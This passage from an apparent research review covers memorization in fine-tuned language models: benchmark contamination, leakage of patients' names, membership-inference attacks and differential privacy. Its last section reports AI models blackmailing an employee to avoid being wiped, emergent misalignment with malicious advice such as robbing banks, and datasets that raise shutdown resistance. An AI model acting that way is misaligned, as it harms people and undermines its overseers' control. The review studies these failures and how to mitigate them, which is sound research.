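| What counted | Runs of five or more words in any sample | Exactly the next 50 tokens |

The difference in starting models is the best-supported explanation, because Liu and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 405B showed that fine-tuning on Murakami's novels restored recall that instruction tuning had hidden. StarCoder2 had not been instruction-tuned, so it had little hidden recall to regain and a lot of existing recall it could lose.

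The measures may also explain some of the conflict. A single wrong token is enough to fail the Java test. The largest model's score for overlapping wording, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.71 to 0.54. But this doesn't prove that the model retained the passages, since any plausible Java shares some wording with the original.

The seven-billion-parameter version provides better evidence that the model kept some of the text. Its extraction rate fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after one epoch, then rose to 11.0% after the second. The researchers had excluded passages that also occurred in the fine-tuning files, so the model could hardly have relearned them there. It must still have stored many of them after the first epoch, when it could complete almost none. Relearning common licence wording doesn't explain the rise either, since licences made up only 11 of the 109 categorized passages the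 model completed at the end. The researchers suggest that the model was adjusting to unfamiliar data, and note that this version of StarCoder2 is oddly weak for its size.

Whether the fine-tuning data appeared in pretraining might also matter. In the experiments on novels, fine-tuning on Woolf's books revived recall, while machine-written stories barely did, although the two also differed in style. The StarCoder2 result fits this pattern because the Java files were new to the model, but Salerno and colleagues used only one fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning StarCoder2 on files from its own pretraining data would show whether using new files caused the drop.

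They did not test why the rate fell most for licences. The largest model's rate for licences from pretraining fell from 76% to 12%, while its rate for program logic fell from 35% to 16%. Unlike the pretraining files, the new files carried copyleft licences, so the model may have started to continue one licence with the wording of another.

### Fine-tuning with added noise

Differential privacy can limit what a model stores about any one passage by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise during training. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) tested this on six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for six epochs on 25 Python repositories newer than the models, once normally and three times with increasingly strict privacy settings.

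They then gave the models the first half of each of 3,000 100-token snippets, sampled five continuations per snippet, and counted both exact and close matches. They discarded snippets that a model could already reproduce before fine-tuning, so the count included only those it became able to reproduce afterward.

Even the mildest setting cut memorization of licences by about 70% and of import statements by nearly 100%, and the stricter settings added little. The figure for licences is rough because only about 20 of the snippets, fewer than 1%, were licences. The mildest setting cut memorization of control flow, the conditions and loops that determine what a program does, by only about 20%, although this may be the code a company most wants to protect.

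Without the added noise, larger models memorized more. This contradicts the advice to choose a larger model for safety. However, it fits the StarCoder2 results for passages with few copies, because Catal and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from their data.

The clearest drawback was that the models became slightly worse at predicting held-out code from the same repositories. Training time, energy use and the share of programming problems the models solved did not change significantly. However, with six models, the statistical test for the share of problems solved can reach significance only if all six change in the same direction, so it could easily miss a moderate loss.

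The study also included 45 problems specific to the 25 repositories, but Catal and colleagues took them from the training files, so solving them doesn't show that a model can write new code for the same project. Prediction of held-out code measures that better, and the noise made those predictions somewhat worse.

### Learning one codebase

Companies fine-tune models on their own code so that the models will follow their conventions. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested this at IBM by fine-tuning two eight-billion-parameter models, Granite and Llama 3.1, on two private codebases, one with 13 million lines of C and C++ and the other with 1.3 million lines of Java.

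With help from the companies' developers, the researchers chose 329 places in held-out files for the models to complete, and checked that the right completion did not occur in the training data. For each output, they took the opening portion that best matched the right completion and counted the single-character edits needed to correct it. For Granite on the C and C++ code, fine-tuning lowered the average from 347 edits to 129 for logging statements and from 84 to 42 for function calls, but raised it from 188 to 229 for the code inside "if" statements.

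Across both codebases, Granite got worse in 5 of 12 categories, all of which involved completing the contents of conditions or loops. It improved where the company's code follows a fixed pattern. The training data did not contain the right completions, so verbatim recall can't explain those improvements. Finkler and colleagues did not measure how often the models reproduced existing company code, so the models may have both learned the company's conventions and memorized passages of its code.

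A second measure, which counted edits over the whole output, improved far more, from 9,834 to 45 for function calls. Most of that improvement came from the model learning when to stop, because the original model kept writing long after it had finished the call.

The researchers had to hold out whole files from training to get realistic results. When the training data included other parts of a test file, the models scored better than developers' experience with new code would suggest. Code within one file is often so similar that randomly splitting passages puts near-copies of the test answers in the training data.

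Fine-tuning on a single repository can also help a model fix bugs there. *SWE-smith* (2025) created artificial bugs in a copy of SymPy, a mathematics library, from just before January 2022. It collected 700 worked solutions and tested models on 22 real SymPy tasks from after that date. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the SymPy solutions solved 21.2% of the tasks, compared with 13.6% for the same model trained on 700 solutions from 100 repositories. Extra training on SymPy raised a larger model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%. Each gain amounts to about two tasks, and performance elsewhere dropped slightly.

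In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for Django, a tool for building websites. They trained a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one. The smaller model matched the stronger one on Django tasks when it was trained on about 8,000 solutions from Django alone, but it fell short when the solutions came from other repositories, even with twice as many.

In both studies the fine-tuning data came from artificial tasks, so it did not contain the real fixes. But SymPy and Django are public, and the models had probably seen them in pretraining. Comparing two versions of the same model removes much of the advantage from that exposure, but it can't rule out that more training on Django made fixes stored in pretraining easier to recall, as training on Murakami's novels did for other books. The results on private codebases are therefore better evidence of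 learning, though those tests covered only short completions.

### A benchmark from twelve repositories

The Django and SymPy tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python repositories. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and the model must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The fixes are public too, so a model could pass by recalling the original fix.

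Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, withheld the information a programmer would need. In one test, they gave the model only the bug report and the repository's name and asked it to name the faulty file. In another, they deleted functions from a file, asked the model to rewrite them, and measured the share of five-token runs in its answer that matched the original code.

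| | SWE-bench Verified | Mostly newer issues, same repositories | Other popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, correct file | 76% | 59% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Opus, matching runs | 34.9% | 18.2% | 13.9% |

A model can sometimes name the right file without seeing the code or recalling a particular fix. Someone who knows how NumPy is organized can often guess where a bug lies, which may be why o3 scored 55% on repositories outside the benchmark. The drop within the same repositories is stronger evidence of recall, because general familiarity should help with old and new issues alike. Newer issues may be harder, but that would not easily explain why the wording of the rewritten functions matched so much less.

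The researchers also gave models the lines before each fix. For 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model, the output matched at least one changed fragment exactly. They did not run this test on newer code, and a fragment can be a single line, so it is unclear how many of these matches a model would have produced anyway.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the benchmark's repositories to estimate how much of the score depends on familiarity with them. They reworded the bug reports, reordered and rewrote some code, and renamed files and functions consistently, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The programs still behaved the same way. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%.

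Renaming alone lowered each model's score by at least six points, while rewording the bug reports lowered it by at most two. In one Django task, an agent reached the same fix with the names changed, but took 217 steps instead of 37. The familiar names had evidently helped it navigate the code. That helps someone who works on Django, but it won't carry over to a company's private code.

The disguise might also have made the tasks harder for any model. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. If its score had dropped in the same proportion as on the benchmark, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, so the check is useful but not conclusive. Each model kept most of its benchmark score under the disguise, so recall inflated the results but did not account for most of them.

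The inflation matters more near the top of the scale, where small differences separate the best models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. Its engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

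Such flaws favor models that remember the original fix. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it solved the task. A good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to give the exact change and its line numbers. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, so the effect on scores is unknown.

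It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, after the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks and stops agents from looking up fixes during the test. The fixes are still older than the models, so the revision can't prevent models from recalling them from training. The best systems now solve nearly every task in the revised benchmark.

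According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic instead looked for signs of memorization in several of these benchmarks when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. This kind of screen works best when a model repeats a fix closely. It could miss tasks where the model remembers only which file to change or what to call a parameter, and remembering that much is enough to solve some tasks.

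## Private records and messages in small fine-tuning sets

Hospitals and banks fine-tune models on private records, and some people fine-tune them on their own messages. These datasets are small, and training usually passes over them several times. A model that reproduces a name from a hospital letter can harm a patient, which is more serious than the inflated test score that results from reproducing a public bug fix.

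### Names that appear only in the inputs

A model that drafts follow-up plans from hospital letters never needs to write a patient's name. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model stores names anyway. They fine-tuned models on three collections with personal details in the input text but never in the target answers. In the main attack, they gave the model the 50 tokens before a name in a training record and checked whether greedy decoding produced the name. The table shows how many names Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, completed before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

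| Collection | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 synthetic financial documents | Choose the type of document | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| 2,553 German pathology reports | Extract facts about a tumour | 0 | 0 |
| 26,306 German discharge letters | Write a follow-up plan | 1 | 1 |

In initial runs on the synthetic documents, the extraction rate was 10.0% before fine-tuning and 11.3% after, so most of the apparent leakage did not come from the fine-tuning data. The documents also reuse stock names such as "John Doe", which a model can easily guess.

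The researchers then made the attack on the discharge letters easier by adding the name's initial to the prompt. The original model completed 25 names, and the fine-tuned models completed 46 on average over five runs. But the number of different names hardly changed, from 15 to 14.

Fine-tuning made the model assign much higher probabilities to the names in the German discharge letters it was trained on. The model may have memorized those names, or it may only have learned where names occur in such letters. Measuring the same change on letters kept out of training would distinguish these explanations.

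A looser count accepts any name that occurs anywhere in the collection, and most of its matches are probably common German surnames or names copied from the prompt. When asked to recover a text it had seen in training, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names from the letters, compared with 1,334 when given the bare prefix. Szep and colleagues conclude that the bare prefix greatly underestimates memorization. But the original model, which had never trained on these private letters, produced 17,282 names with the same prompt.

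### Frequency, task and model size

How often a name occurred in the letters explained only 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. In Hubble, more copies of a biography made recall much more reliable, but those copies repeated the whole text, whereas a surgeon's name may occur in hundreds of letters with different words before it each time. Names in letter headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. The analysis also used the looser count, so lucky guesses of common surnames make the result less reliable.

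Earlier research found that models memorize more when they learn to write summaries or dialogue than when they learn to classify, but here the classification set leaked the most. The three sets differ in language, size and realism, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task. In a narrower test on the pathology reports, the number of leaked names differed by at most one between models that answered in a fixed format and models that did not.

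Larger models completed more names after fine-tuning, but they had also completed more before it, so size seems to have mattered mainly because larger models are better at guessing. Given the first letter, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 completed 44 different names before fine-tuning and 36 after, while the one-billion version completed 9 before and 12 after. All three models with at least four billion parameters completed fewer different names after fine-tuning than before.

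### How the defences compared

Szep and colleagues tried four defences. Differential privacy adds noise during training. Unlearning trains the finished model to assign lower probabilities to chosen names, and a variant penalises those names during fine-tuning instead. Preference training teaches the finished model to favour text with the personal details masked. The table shows results for the discharge letters. Each result is an average of three to five runs, except those for the original model.

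| | Task score | Names completed, first letter given | Different names by the looser count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 25 | 719 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 1,081 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 273 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 | 1,161 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 | 1,007 |

The number of names completed fell by about 40%, from 46 to 27. The original model completed 25, so by this measure almost all of the increase from fine-tuning was gone. The paper still describes the reduction as leaving a lot of room for improvement.

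The penalty during fine-tuning backfired. In one run, the model completed 6,841 names, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning from the same random seed. Preference training worked best on a model with eight billion parameters, which then completed only 3 names. The original version of that model had completed 83, so the training probably taught it to avoid writing names in general.

The paper describes differential privacy as unstable to train in one passage and as the most stable approach in another. Task scores barely varied across repeated runs, which supports the second description for those scores, but there were only three runs.

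### Stopping before the model recites

Stopping training early can limit memorization if developers know when to stop. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. Verbatim recall rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the loss on held-out text or the task score reached its best. Developers commonly keep the version with the lowest held-out loss, which may therefore have already memorized a good deal of its training data. Medical phrases, questions and names were most at risk of being memorized.

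The researchers used an n-gram score to flag passages the model might soon recite in full. The score is the percentage of four-, five- and six-token runs in the true continuation that also appear anywhere in the model's output. A 20-token continuation contains 17 runs of four, 16 of five and 15 of six, or 48 in all. If the output shares only one nine-token stretch with it, 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 of those runs match, and the score is about 31. Passages that the model recited in full after the next epoch usually had higher scores than passages it never recited.

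Stopping fine-tuning once the average score on the training set passed 20 cut the average share of recited passages across six models from 18.4% to 8.3%. It also left task performance about 7 to 9 points below the best. That is a large loss for a medical tool, although it is described as minimal in the paper's abstract.

Another method penalizes runs of tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts much more confidently than the original model does. It reduced recall further, to 5.5%, with a smaller loss of 5 points, but it requires running the original model during training. All these rates are for 20-token continuations, which are easier to match by chance than the usual 50-token ones.

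### Whether LoRA stores less

LoRA usually stores less of the training data than full fine-tuning does, but how much less depends on LoRA's settings. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models for ten epochs on scientific papers and ran the models' output through a plagiarism detector. When the training set contained 20 copies of each text, the detector found paraphrases of training texts in over half of the output after full fine-tuning and in almost none after LoRA.

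This was a lenient test. The models wrote from an empty prompt, so an attacker who knows part of a record might extract more. GPT-2 is also small. The researchers report one learning rate for all methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may simply have learned less.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, used a harder test. They fine-tuned models on medical questions mixed with real medical records, some of which appeared ten times, and then prompted the models with up to 500 tokens of a record. With tuned learning rates, LoRA was about as accurate as full fine-tuning. It reduced recall of the records by up to a factor of ten, but the effect depended on the rank, which is the width of the two thin matrices that LoRA trains. The table shows the share of passages for which Llama 3.2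 3B reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

| LoRA rank | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with one copy | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Records with ten copies | 0% | 0.3% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 50% |

At high ranks, LoRA did little to stop models from reproducing duplicated records, but models rarely reproduced records that appeared only once, whatever the rank. Removing duplicates may therefore matter more than the choice of method. *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024), a thesis on medical fine-tuning, also found that memorization rises with rank and then levels off. Bossy and colleagues suggest that Wang and Li saw almost no copying under LoRA because the models Wang and Li used were too small.

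### Finding out who was in the data

Training on a private record can harm the person it describes even if nobody extracts the record. If a clinic that treats only one disease fine-tunes a model on its letters, anyone who can show that a particular patient's letter was in the training set learns the diagnosis.

In April 2026, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues presented a membership attack that works on models it was not built for, in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*. They fine-tuned ten models on three text collections, so they knew which texts each model had seen. They trained a small classifier to recognize those texts by comparing each fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's. They tested it on seven other transformers, each fine-tuned for three epochs on about 10,000 texts. On average, the classifier ranked a training text above an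 unseen one 91% of the time.

The attack identified 37.5% of training texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts. If an investigator checked 10,000 letters, 100 of them from the training set, it would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag 99, so most flagged letters would be false alarms. At a stricter setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unseen texts, it would correctly flag about 17 letters and wrongly flag about 10.

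The attacker needs the text itself, the original model, and the fine-tuned model's scores for every token in the vocabulary. That puts models with downloadable weights at risk but not most commercial services. The attack works less well on texts that the original model had already learned, because fine-tuning changes their probabilities less.

Texts in a small fine-tuning set are more exposed because each one gets a larger share of the training and is repeated in every epoch. The scaling law for membership inference also supports this, since 10,000 texts of 128 tokens total only 1.28 million tokens, which gives a seven-billion-parameter model more than 5,000 parameters per token.

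Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, trace the membership signal to the tokens that a model gets wrong. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so the increase is largest where the model was most wrong. The token's probability rises even if it still isn't the model's first choice. At the positions where the model guesses wrong, the attack separately adds up the rises and the falls in the correct token's log-probability, then divides one total by the other.

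This attack caught 54% of training texts after one epoch of full fine-tuning on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 90% after three, with false alarms on 1% of unseen texts. *Win-k* (2025) likewise reports that a 160-million-parameter model became vulnerable after one or two epochs. For Llama 2, the same attack caught 99.0% of training texts after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA. Some of that gap could again be because LoRA changed the model less overall.

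### Clones built from private messages

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built clones of 12 people from their private messages, with the consent of both sides of each conversation. The best clones used Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on a person's message history, and a memory module that summarized the messages and added relevant summaries to the prompt.

In all, 114 friends, relatives and acquaintances of these people chatted for three minutes with either the person or a clone. They took the best clone for the real person in 44% of chats. They recognized the real person as human in only 71%, so they often doubted genuine replies too. The best clone made by prompting alone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed in 25%, about the same as a model fine-tuned on just 500 examples. Fine-tuning a clone cost less than five dollars in computing.

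The fine-tuned clone passed in 44% of chats with the memory module and 42% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. On personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, the module raised the average rating for seeming human from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7. On general topics the rating fell slightly, partly because the clone forced remembered details into the conversation.

The facts the clone demonstrably had access to were therefore in the module's summaries, which covered up to 11 years of messages and included details such as a person's quiz competitions between 2018 and 2020. The owner can read and delete these summaries. Readers can't tell from the chats how many facts fine-tuning also stored in the model's parameters, since a clone without the module could pass by inventing a plausible holiday. An extraction test on old messages would give a better estimate. The answer also matters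 to the friends and relatives whose messages are in the training data.

### What differential privacy promises

Informally, as Savine puts it, differential privacy requires that the result of an analysis should hardly depend on whether any one individual is in the data. The formal version compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one record. For a training procedure M and any set S of models it might produce,

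Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which Szep and colleagues set at 10⁻⁵.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's only record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, a model trained with ε = 2 can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises the attacker's confidence to at most 7.4/8.4, or 88%. With ε = 6, the limit is 99.8%, which guarantees almost no protection. Actual leakage can be much lower than the limit, and training with ε = 6 did reduce leakage from the discharge letters. On the synthetic documents, it lowered accuracy from 87% to 75% but reduced the number of completed names only from 3,601 to 3,563.

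The formula covers a single record, so it fulfills the informal promise to protect a person only if each person has one record. If Anna has four, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to 4 × 2 = 8, and the limit on the attacker's confidence rises from 88% to 99.97%. This case is realistic, since the medical collection that Bossy and colleagues used has 1,304 records for 296 patients.

Developers can instead treat all of a patient's records as one unit, but they need to know which records belong together. Szep and colleagues lacked that information for their letters. Even this stronger version would not cover Anna's name in her sister's file, because differential privacy limits what a model reveals about the people who contributed data, not about other people mentioned in it.

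### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their models contain no personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

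The Board's opinion lists membership inference and regurgitation of training data among the attacks that a model should withstand. By that standard, a failed attempt to extract training data is not enough to show that a model is anonymous, and a fully fine-tuned model whose training texts an attacker can identify 99% of the time would be hard to call anonymous. The Board also gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, which cannot count as anonymous. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model fine-tuned on someone's messages to imitate how they write.

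The opinion does not bind companies directly, but if a national regulator does not follow it, other regulators or the European Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision. Its reach also depends on what the GDPR counts as personal data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed narrowing that definition so that information would not be personal for a company with no realistic way to identify the person. That would change little for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, because the hospital knows who its patients are.

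## Behaviour trained on narrow examples

Developers also fine-tune models to change how they behave, for instance to make them refuse dangerous requests. They can't train on every situation a model will meet, so they need the behaviour to carry over to new cases. Sometimes it barely does, but in some experiments a few thousand examples on one subject changed a model's answers on subjects the examples never mention.

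### Training on cases that resemble the test

In 2025, Anthropic tested models on fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

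The researchers first generated dilemmas much like those in the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the harmful action. For a second version, they told the model that wrote the responses to weigh its principles carefully, then deleted that instruction before training. The new responses explained why the harmful action would be wrong. In a third dataset, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. The table shows how often the trained models took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

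| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right action with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of a separate automated audit, which puts models in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The model trained on advice matched the best test score and did best in the audit.

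The model generalized, but only to cases similar to its training examples. The narrow result isn't memorization, because the test dilemmas were not in the training data. The model that can write a new scone recipe but fails at soup recipes generalizes in the same way.

The advice data was further from the test, and its answers were also better. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely below that of the untrained model, so the unfamiliar setting did little by itself. A fairer comparison would apply the same rewriting to the test-like dilemmas and repeat the audit.

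Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In further runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. In a comparison of models trained on different amounts of this material, those that recalled more of its content also blackmailed less. That is weak evidence against this possibility, since a larger collection could improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully applied to themselves what they had learned about Claude.

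Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But training against a measured failure can generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and in audits with longer conversations. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked on only one.

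### Harmful answers from insecure code

Narrow training can also have the opposite effect, changing a model's behaviour beyond the kind of task it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

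Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

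Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such effect, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning in general can explain it. The researchers also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and found about as much misalignment, which means that training on bad advice does more than erase a model's training to refuse.

The strength of the effect varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports only 4.5% for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on bad medical advice. The effect also depends on the share of bad examples. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but code required 75% bad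 examples.

Repeating the training examples adds little misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports average misalignment rates for Llama 3.1 8B of 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. Slack and Al Moubayed, however, found that verbatim recall rose steeply over the first few epochs. The models and data differ, but this suggests that broad misalignment doesn't depend on memorizing the examples. It seems to depend instead on learning the narrow task, since misalignment increased as training loss fell in most runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026).

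Some harmful examples contribute far more to misalignment than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on a chosen 5% of the harmful examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. Removing a fifth of the harmful examples could even raise the rate by ten percentage points, depending on which ones the researchers removed, so the number of harmful examples is a poor predictor of how misaligned the model becomes.

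### Small datasets with unexpected effects

Betley and colleagues later found that harmless training data can also change a model's behaviour broadly. When they trained a model on outdated bird names, it began to answer as if it were the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six such datasets in that work. They also mention a case from ordinary development, in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest.

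Ye and colleagues built an automated search for more such datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. An AI model wrote or rewrote datasets, and the program fine-tuned a small model on each one and checked whether a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, became more common. Other AI models judged whether the data looked ordinary and tried to predict its effect. The search found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, and many also made the chosen behaviour more common in larger models from other developers.

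Machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model scored 86% on the same datasets. The effects are therefore partly predictable from the text, though people mostly miss the clues.

The search shows that such datasets exist but not how common they are, because it selected the few that worked. Some of the effects may also be small, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour rose above the margin of error for the original model and appeared in at least three test responses.

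### Selecting a speaker

A model predicting the next word of a web page has to take into account who is writing, because a nurse, a con artist and a Victorian naturalist would continue the same sentence differently. A pretrained model may therefore already represent many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning may make one of them more likely instead of storing the new examples. Anthropic calls a version of this idea the persona selection model.

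A model could start imitating a malicious programmer after very few examples. Suppose it initially treats a careful programmer as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write each insecure program in the training data. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. Twenty make the malicious programmer about 1,000 times as likely as the careful one. Training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it favours a similar shift, because imitating a malicious programmer lowers the loss on all 6,000 programs, while memorizing one program lowers the loss only on that program. A model imitating a malicious programmer would also give malicious advice about money.

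Wang and colleagues looked for such speakers inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They then strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

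The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test.

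The researchers chose the features for their effect on misalignment, so it is expected that those features control it. It is more informative that so many of them represent characters or a tone of voice, rather than anything about code or medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

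Behavioural tests support the same explanation. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be sycophantic or to invent facts in one subject did the same in others, though malice carried over less strongly. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of bad financial advice in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, 30.6% of its next answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when the same text appeared as documents. The difference must therefore come from how the prompt presented the text, including who seemed to be speaking. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

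### Objections to the speaker explanation

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave less malicious answers to questions farther from their training data. If fine-tuning had simply replaced a helpful speaker with a malicious one, the models should have misbehaved about equally on every subject. The researchers took 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73. The researchers appear to have calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so individual answers are probably harder to predict.

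When the researchers kept the content of the examples but changed their format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as short computer functions, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that bad medical and financial advice changed a model internally in the same way, but insecure code did not. Removing the change associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

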